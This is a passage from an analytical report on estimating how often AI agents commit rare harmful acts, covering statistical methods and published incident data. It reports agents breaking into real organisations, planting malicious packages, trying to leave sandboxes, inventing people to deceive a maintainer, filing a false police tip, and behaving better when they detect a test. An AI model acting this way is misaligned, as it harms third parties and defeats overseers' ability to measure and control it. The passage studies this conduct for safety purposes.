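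He also suggests that harm can come from a whole network of agents, users and infrastructure rather than from any single member. One of his examples is the German petrol market, where pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together. Ranking those algorithms by individual risk would not have revealed the problem, because collusion requires at least two participants.

The human evidence is a good reason to look for concentration of harm among agents, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how strong that concentration is. The finding that 6% of boys committed half of the offences depends on how much boys differ, and agent configurations may not differ to the same degree. Measuring concentration among agents would require records of the model version, instructions, tools and user for each harmful act, and of how many harmless tasks each configuration completed.

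### Unequal severity

Even if every agent committed harmful acts at the same rate, a few agents could cause most of the damage, because some harmful acts do far more harm than others. Harms are heavy-tailed when the worst ones are rare but make up a large share of the total. Airline deaths fit this description in 2025, when a single accident caused about two-thirds of them.

When harms are heavy-tailed, the average of a sample is usually too low. Suppose one harmful act in 10,000 costs $100 million and the rest cost $1,000 each. The expected cost of an act is then about $11,000, of which $10,000 comes from the rare disasters. A study of 1,000 harmful acts has a 90% chance of including no disasters, which would make its average $1,000. If it includes even one, its average is over $100,000. These errors balance out over many studies, but a single study will probably underestimate the harm.

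Real losses seldom come in just two sizes. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is:

(*x*₀/*x*)^*α*

Here *x*₀ is the smallest possible loss, and a smaller *α* makes extreme losses more common. With an *α* of 1.1, the largest 0.1% of losses account for 53% of the expected total, and a sample of 100 losses has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If *α* is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite expected loss, so in practice the expected loss depends on the largest possible loss. Analysts can use extreme-value methods to try to estimate the losses missing from a sample by extrapolating from the largest ones observed.

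Total damage also depends on whether the riskier agents are the ones that can do the most harm. Suppose that 1% of agents control payment systems, where a harmful act costs $1 million, while a harmful act by any other agent costs $1,000. If the payment agents commit harmful acts at ten times the rate of the others, the population does about eight times as much damage as one with the same number of harmful acts but equal rates across agents. Multiplying the number of harmful acts by their average severity gives the right total only if the average is over the acts that occur. An average over what each agent could do would miss the difference, because it is the same for both populations.

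Frequent offenders committed more serious offences in one of the two Philadelphia cohorts but not in the other. Wolfgang and colleagues scored each offence for injury, theft and damage. Among the boys born in 1945, chronic offenders' acts were about as serious as those of boys with two to four offences. Among those born in 1958, 27% of the chronic offenders' acts reached the highest range of scores, compared with 19% for the less frequent repeat offenders. The link between frequency and seriousness could easily be weaker for agents. A cheap agent that often deletes the wrong files could commit the most harmful acts, while an agent that runs part of a power grid could do more damage in a single act.

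### The unilateralist's curse

A large group can also cause harm even when all its members have good values and equally good judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actions that any member of a group can take alone but that affect everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but has to estimate whether it would. A harmful action will therefore be taken if just one member misjudges it badly enough to think it would do more good than harm.

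One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they "could do little harm". Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbit population grew dramatically and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, the action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* agents sees *V* plus an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose several agents each discover the same unrepaired software flaw and consider publishing it to warn users. Publication would do more harm than good, with a value of −1, because attackers would react faster than users. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication to be good. The chance that at least one agent publishes rises quickly:

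| Agents that could publish | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The formula is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, but *p* is now the chance of an honest mistake, so better values would not remove this risk. The agent that publishes differs from the rest only because it happened to make the largest error. It would look like the one bad agent in the group, but removing it would do little to prevent the next case.

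Copies of one model may be less prone to the curse than this suggests, because they may share their errors. If all twenty agents made the same estimate, the chance of publication would be 16% instead of 97%. Different instructions and information would make their estimates differ, which would raise that chance.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each member becomes less willing to act alone. Members could share their information, vote, follow existing institutions, or require a higher estimate before acting. If values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold for four agents is 1 instead of 0. In the software example, this would cut the chance of publication by four agents from 50% to 9%. If publishing were good, with a value of +1, at least one of the four would still publish 94% of the time.

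The curse also occurs in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. Useful actions then happen too rarely because the most pessimistic member decides. Agents that can each veto a shared project could cause this problem by being too cautious.

The main objection to the principle is that much past progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and they accept that Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government study of the Vietnam War, if he had been a conformist. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only because it offset other pressures that made people too conformist.

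The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further. It argues that those pressures, such as loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, still exist, so a general rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. It says people who want to stop an action should point to its specific harms. A reader commented that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good. When members have different values, it no longer follows that they will act too often. This weakens the case for the principle in human politics, and it means the model does not cover agents whose values diverge.

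In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often limit the curse. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

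The historical objection also seems weaker for agents than for people. Fear of prison, loyalty to friends and the effort of acting alone have held back people who might otherwise have acted unilaterally, but they may not hold back agents. Training, permissions and human approval have to restrain agents instead, and whether these are enough depends on how each developer and user sets them up.

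## Estimating a rate too small to appear in tests

The calculations so far assume the rate of harmful acts is known, but a developer has to estimate it. A rate that matters across millions of agents can be far too low to show up in a test of a few thousand tasks.

### The rule of three

If an agent commits a harmful act with probability *p* per task, the chance that it completes *n* independent test tasks without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so an agent with a rate above 3/*n* would complete all *n* tasks without a harmful act less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, the "rule of three", to surgeons who had performed more than 30 operations in a row without a disaster.

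After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000, so a million uses could still produce 300 harmful acts. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean tests. Lowering it to one in ten billion per agent-year, the chance of the catastrophe in the earlier example, would take 30 billion clean agent-years. That is almost 14 years of running all the agents that IDC forecasts for 2030.

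An agent that never does harm would also pass all 10,000 tests, so the upper limit is not an estimate of the agent's rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit in further calculations as a precaution may backfire. Suppose an old agent commits a harmful act in one task out of 1,000, and a new one has completed 1,000 tasks without any. Treating the new agent's limit of 3 in 1,000 as its rate would make the old agent look safer, although the evidence weakly favours the new one.

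A Bayesian analysis estimates the rate itself by combining the test results with a prior, which is a distribution of beliefs about the rate before testing. When the tests produce no harmful acts, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 10,000 such tests, two standard priors that are meant to assume very little give estimates of about 100 and 50 harmful acts per million.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios in 100 variations each, and the agent does the same thing in every variation of a scenario, they count as only 100 tests and the upper limit is 3%. If graders miss half of all harmful acts, the limit doubles.

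Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Testing one machine would almost certainly miss such a fault, but with 100,000 machines in use, it would cause about 20 failures a year.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An ordinary test records only whether the model did something harmful, and ignores how close it came. Jones and colleagues use that missing information to forecast behaviour that never occurred in the test. Their method, published in February 2025, works as follows:

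1. Collect *m* test queries from the same source as the *n* queries that the model will receive in use, where *n* is much larger.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of about 0.1%.
3. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
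4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the riskiest 1/*n* of queries, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst query among *n*.

If *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, the fitted line is log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *a* is negative. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the forecast score:

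*ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of *S* falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the accuracy of the forecasts is better evidence for it.

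As an illustration, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 and the riskiest has one in 1,000. A line through just those two points gives:

| Riskiest query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −2.44 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.91 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.40 | 22% |

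If the model answered each of the 1,000 test queries once, it would almost certainly give no harmful answers, and the rule of three would then set an upper limit of 3,000 harmful answers per million. The estimate from the line is about nine per million. But nearly nine-tenths of those would come from queries riskier than any in the test, so the lower figure depends on the line staying straight where there are no data.

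Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, forecast from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the result with what happened in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For the chance of at least one harmful output, they reused queries to simulate up to 500,000. The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into typical factors:

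| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The straight line clearly beats the baseline, but its average error is still large, at 47-fold. Its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which means that the others missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The straight line also underestimated the worst query less often than the baseline did (34% of the time, against 72%), which matters because underestimates make a model look safer than it is.

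A second set of tests is closer to value divergence. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, such as to act as a health assistant. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written answers is also weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

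*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applies the same line to agents' tasks, describes two ways the line can be wrong. The true curve may bend, as it would if the scores followed a normal distribution. Or some kind of task may be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. Suppose one task in 50,000 asks an agent to help install its own replacement, and the agent sabotages half of those tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of including none of them, in which case the line would reflect only the other tasks. A million uses would include about 20 such tasks and ten acts of sabotage.

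The forecasts also reached only about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, because the extra distance is small on a logarithmic scale, but they could not check it.

### Making rare outputs common

The straight-line method needs elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of compute to measure when they are small. As a shortcut, Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In an April 2026 paper, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure the probability of any harmful answer.

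Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that does harm more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to give it:

estimated probability = average of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

Here *x* is an answer, *h*(*x*) is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and *P* and *Q* are its probabilities under the original and altered models. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives each of those harmful answers 1,000 times as often. In 500 answers, the original model has a 95% chance of giving no harmful answers, while the altered model gives about 50. Each harmful answer is weighted by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), or 1/1,000, so the estimate is about 0.05/500, or one in 10,000, the original model's true rate.

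On real models, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling requires. The method can fail if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, because a limited sample may then contain no examples of it.

Their direct measurements show why one answer per query is too few. Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier example, was one of five models that they tested on the same harmful requests:

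| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Three of these models look almost equally safe after one try, with rates of 1.0% to 1.6%, but after 10,000 tries their rates range from 27% to 74%. Even for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the rate rises from one request in 300 to more than one in six.

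A small change in wording can matter more than the choice of model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Phi-4 had about a one-in-200-billion chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, which asked for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. With one of the rewordings, the chance was about one in 670. An estimate for a single query is therefore nearly useless for predicting how a model will respond when people ask for the same thing in their own words.

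Estimates for many queries are more reliable. Using 30% of the rewordings, Angell and colleagues reliably predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because the split was random and rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides.

The same idea works for the questions a model receives. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models' failures cluster in certain kinds of question. The researchers tested those kinds more often, corrected the estimates for the oversampling, and measured error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%.

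Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts in stages, each more extreme than the last, and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. For example, four stages that each keep one prompt in ten would identify a one-in-10,000 event. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long output. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they say the results can be used to compare models, not to estimate rates in actual use.

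### From queries to agents

Both forecasting papers mainly study single answers, but an agent's task can involve hundreds of actions. If each of 300 actions had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being harmful, the chance per task would be about 0.3%, so a rate per answer can be about 300 times lower than the rate per task. In reality, the actions aren't independent. An agent that gets a wrong file path at step 10 may face a choice at step 200 that no test of isolated steps would have included.

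In principle, a tester could apply the straight-line method to whole tasks, with an elicitation probability for each task instead of each query, but the number of actions required makes this difficult. Jones and colleagues took at least 100 answers per query when they measured elicitation probabilities by repetition. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each, with 300 actions per run, would take 30 million actions.

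Importance sampling also becomes harder over several turns. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend it by multiplying the corrections for each turn, with a simulated user between turns, but small mismatches then compound. If each correction varied independently by about 30% around its average, the estimate would need roughly six times as many samples after 20 turns and 5,500 times as many after 100.

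An agent acts on files, websites and accounts that change while it works. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting dilemma at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Reproducing all those systems for a test may be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

They solved this by having a second model imitate the tools. They tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and used a third model to tell real continuations from simulated ones. When the imitator had no help, the third model mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. That is impressive for coding, where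 a copy of the code recreates much of the environment. The environment of an agent that negotiates with strangers by email would be harder to simulate.

A test can also mislead because the model detects that it is a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a more varied set of transcripts. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

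A model that recognises tests could make the rule of three much less reliable. If it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, 10,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 100, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. Adding more tests of the same kind would help little. This is a worst case, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, or may not act differently if it does.

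There is some evidence that models act differently when they know they are being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, in which models misbehaved more after researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested. But Li and colleagues note that tests could also overstate misbehavior, if a model behaves badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real.

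Some evaluators have already refused to trust such results. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess another model's alignment for the same reason. Counting such remarks is a useful check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares their frequency in tests and in real use, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

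Test designers often choose difficult or alarming situations, which helps them find flaws but gives the wrong mix of cases for estimating a rate. Williams and colleagues instead took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. For types of bad behaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models, this method correctly predicted whether the frequency rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

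It was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This was 21 times as common as forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real systems. Without those differences, the largest error for any type of behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

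### What beta tests and data from use can correct

A beta test, in which a limited group of people use an agent before its general release, corrects several of these problems. The agents carry out whole tasks on real systems, and users bring requests that test designers would not have thought of. The model also gets fewer cues that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, signs that the model recognised a test were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, far closer than in conventional alignment tests. But any harm is real, so a beta test is a poor way to look for catastrophic behaviour unless the agents lack the access needed to cause a catastrophe.

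Outsiders can get part of the benefit from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the typical error rose only from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. They caution that nobody has shown the same for agents.

Beta tests help much less with detecting rare failures. If 10,000 people each gave an agent 20 tasks a day for 30 days, that would be six million tasks. If the tasks were independent and none led to a harmful act, the upper limit on the rate would be one harmful act per two million tasks. Under that limit, a million agents each doing 7,300 tasks a year could still commit up to 3,650 harmful acts a year. Williams and colleagues make the same point about their own method. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million, but it would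 occur about 100 times in a billion.

Data from full-scale use can keep lowering the limit after release. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting their line as queries arrive, so that a developer can see when the riskiest queries start to approach a dangerous level. Refitting also catches gradual changes in what people ask for, which an earlier beta test would miss. But Zhao notes that a change in the software, its configuration or its environment can invalidate a reliability claim, so a year without recorded failures may be weak evidence that an agent is reliable if its model was replaced last week.

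Neither kind of data helps with a condition that has never occurred. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He thinks examining a model's internals is more promising here than sampling its behaviour, though his team's language-model experiments used very small models of one to four layers.

Developers still rely on judgement for the most serious risks. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to any measured rate.

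## What rates have been observed in AI agents

Published incident reports seldom include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is an exception. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which an agent gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

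All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the agents connected. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag, came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and broke into that company instead. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the agent used against a security firm. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

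### Three incidents, six runs

The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The rate is 4.3 per 100,000 (one in 23,500) when counting runs, or 2.1 per 100,000 (one in 47,000) when counting incidents.

Counting runs is better for estimating total harm, because each of the four runs involved a separate break-in. But these runs provide less evidence than four unrelated break-ins would, because all four agents made the same mistake about the same name. If all six runs were independent, the data would be consistent with a true rate of about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000, but the shared mistake makes the real uncertainty wider.

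The count was also incomplete. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic reported that the July search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That makes seven runs, but the seventh can't simply be added to the earlier calculation, because it came from outside the 141,006. Dividing all seven by the about 481 million transcripts in a later, much broader scan would give one in 69 million. That lower rate wouldn't mean the agents were safer, because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, where an agent had far less reason to break into anything.

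Even the 141,006 runs are very mixed. They cover several models, and although an agent could have obtained internet access in all of them, the way out was open and the exercise had stalled in only some. The rate in that smaller group must be higher than one in 23,500, and later experiments suggest it may be thousands of times higher.

### Rates when the circumstances recur

For the September assessment, Anthropic built simulations that recreated the main features of the incidents. In one, the agent faced a capture-the-flag task on a realistic simulated internet, and the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. A run counted as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of 150 runs.

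A second set of scenarios gave the agent ordinary coding tasks, such as data engineering, that it could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
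| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5's 82% is about 19,000 times the average rate in the July review. The table also shows that a model's rate varies too much between tests for a single figure to make much sense. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox but did much better than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag runs. In a third scenario, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, none of these eight models attacked.

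These percentages are probably higher than a fixed set of tasks would produce, because another AI system ran the simulation and tried to bring out bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the agent also correctly described its situation as fake in some way, so it might have treated real people better.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, using seven models. The testers had deliberately allowed access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

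| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the same nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. With so few runs, the true rate under these conditions could be from about 10% to 36%. This range assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not entirely, because one agent left messages and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

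The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with Mythos 5's rate would complete nine runs without an unsanctioned action about 12% of the time.

### Why exposure to rare circumstances matters so much

An average rate can be tiny even when an agent almost always does harm in some particular situation. If *s* is the share of runs in which the situation arises, *r* is the rate of harmful runs when it does, and harm is negligible otherwise, then:

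average rate = *s* × *r*

If *r* were 82%, about seven of the 141,006 runs would need to have involved the dangerous situation to produce six harmful runs. If *r* were 21%, as in the AISI runs, about 29 would. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many runs involved the situation, and the runs used several models. Still, an average of one harmful run in 23,500 is compatible with agents that nearly always misbehave when a task is impossible and the internet is open.

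The total then depends on how often agents meet that situation and how they behave in it. Suppose it arises in one run out of 20,000 and leads to harm 82% of the time. A developer releases a better model that does harm only 33% of the time, but people give it harder tasks and more access, so the situation arises in one run out of 1,000. The average rate of harm rises about eightfold, from about 4 to 33 per 100,000 runs.

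Some of the conditions for this behaviour are already common. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots work on the open internet all the time, and people often give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. But these agents aren't instructed to attack anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use for that reason, and because its released models have safeguards that the tested ones lacked. However, its sandbox results come from ordinary coding tasks, so crossing boundaries isn't confined to hacking exercises.

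A single sentence in an agent's context can also change how often it acts harmfully. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and never without the reminder. A tester who put the reminder right before the critical step would therefore measure a much lower rate of harmful actions than users would see in a long task.

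Replays also corrected an early impression that the newest model was the safest. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that the internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was probably lucky.

How much that matters depends on whether the model's successive decisions are independent. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If instead the model tends to repeat the same decision, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

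### Rates for older and newer models

A newer model can fail much less often than its predecessors in the same situation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's published findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time in a test of destructive actions in live systems, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. At these rates, Mythos Preview would have to face about 31 times as many such situations as Opus 4.5 to produce the same number of failures. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned release so far, but also more capable of working around restrictions and used with more autonomy than any earlier one.

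With a spread that wide, a few agents on an old model could cause most of the failures. If 90% of agents ran on Mythos Preview and 10% on Opus 4.5, and all met such situations equally often, they would fail in about 3.2% of those situations, and the Opus 4.5 agents would cause more than three-quarters of the failures. The population's average would depend more on how many people keep using a worse model, perhaps because it is cheaper, than on how safe the best model is.

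### Which of these acts show value divergence

These rates measure what agents will attempt. Only the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents clearly count as harmful acts, since real organisations lost control of their data or systems. The re-enactments were simulations, so they harmed nobody. AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 unsanctioned actions it identified, although a human reviewer had to stop one agent that came close to causing it.

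It is harder to decide whether an act came from divergent values or from a mistake. Anthropic at first described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The prompt had said that the agents could not reach the internet, so they could reasonably have assumed that real systems were part of the simulation, and on this reading their actions were honest mistakes.

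By September Anthropic had revised its view, mainly because of Mythos 5. Researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the PyPI run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In replays of one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which the model said it might be real from 11% to 88%, but the model continued about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet. An agent that acknowledges it may be hurting real people and continues anyway is accepting harm that its developer would reject, which is value divergence.

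AISI's own investigation supports the same conclusion. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A mistaken belief that everyone was simulated cannot explain those cases. The investigation found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

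The Opus 4.7 incident looks more like an error about permission. The model knew that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the company 69% of the time. The rate was 67% with added proof that the company was a long-established business, 23% with a banner saying that access was not permitted, and zero with a note from the operator forbidding access. With the banner, nearly all of the actions involved reading rather than changing anything. But Anthropic also calls the behaviour reckless, because the model almost never checked whether it had permission.

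The early version of Opus 4.6 showed the least sign of divergence at the outset. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a faulty command kept the exercise going. It then broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. In a count of incidents, this run has the same weight as the PyPI run.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, adds four milder categories:

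- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

The last of these breaks a rule without obviously harming anyone, whereas taking data without paying has a victim. The forms are harder to classify. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, falsely saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The false statement alone doesn't show whether the model was willing to deceive the police or treated the form as one more page to fill in during a test.

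None of the rates measured so far can be used as *p*, the probability of a harmful act from value divergence. Some count attempts, some include errors, and all depend heavily on the situation.

### Why incident counts give no rate

The October report lists kinds of behaviour but not how many runs the company examined to find them, so a reader can't tell whether they happen once in a thousand runs or once in a hundred million. Most public records of AI incidents also omit the number of runs.

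Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three things that can raise the number of reports: a higher rate of harm per unit of use, more use, and a greater tendency for people to notice and report harm. As a formula:

reported incidents = rate × exposure × share reported

Invented figures show how little the count reveals:

| | Harmful acts per million tasks | Tasks | Share reported | Reports |
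| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year | 10 | 100 million | 10% | 100 |
| This year, if agents got riskier | 20 | 100 million | 10% | 200 |
| This year, if people used them more | 10 | 200 million | 10% | 200 |
| This year, if people reported more | 10 | 100 million | 20% | 200 |
| This year, if agents got safer but use and reporting doubled | 5 | 200 million | 20% | 200 |

The number of reports doubles in all four versions of this year, including the one in which agents became twice as safe.

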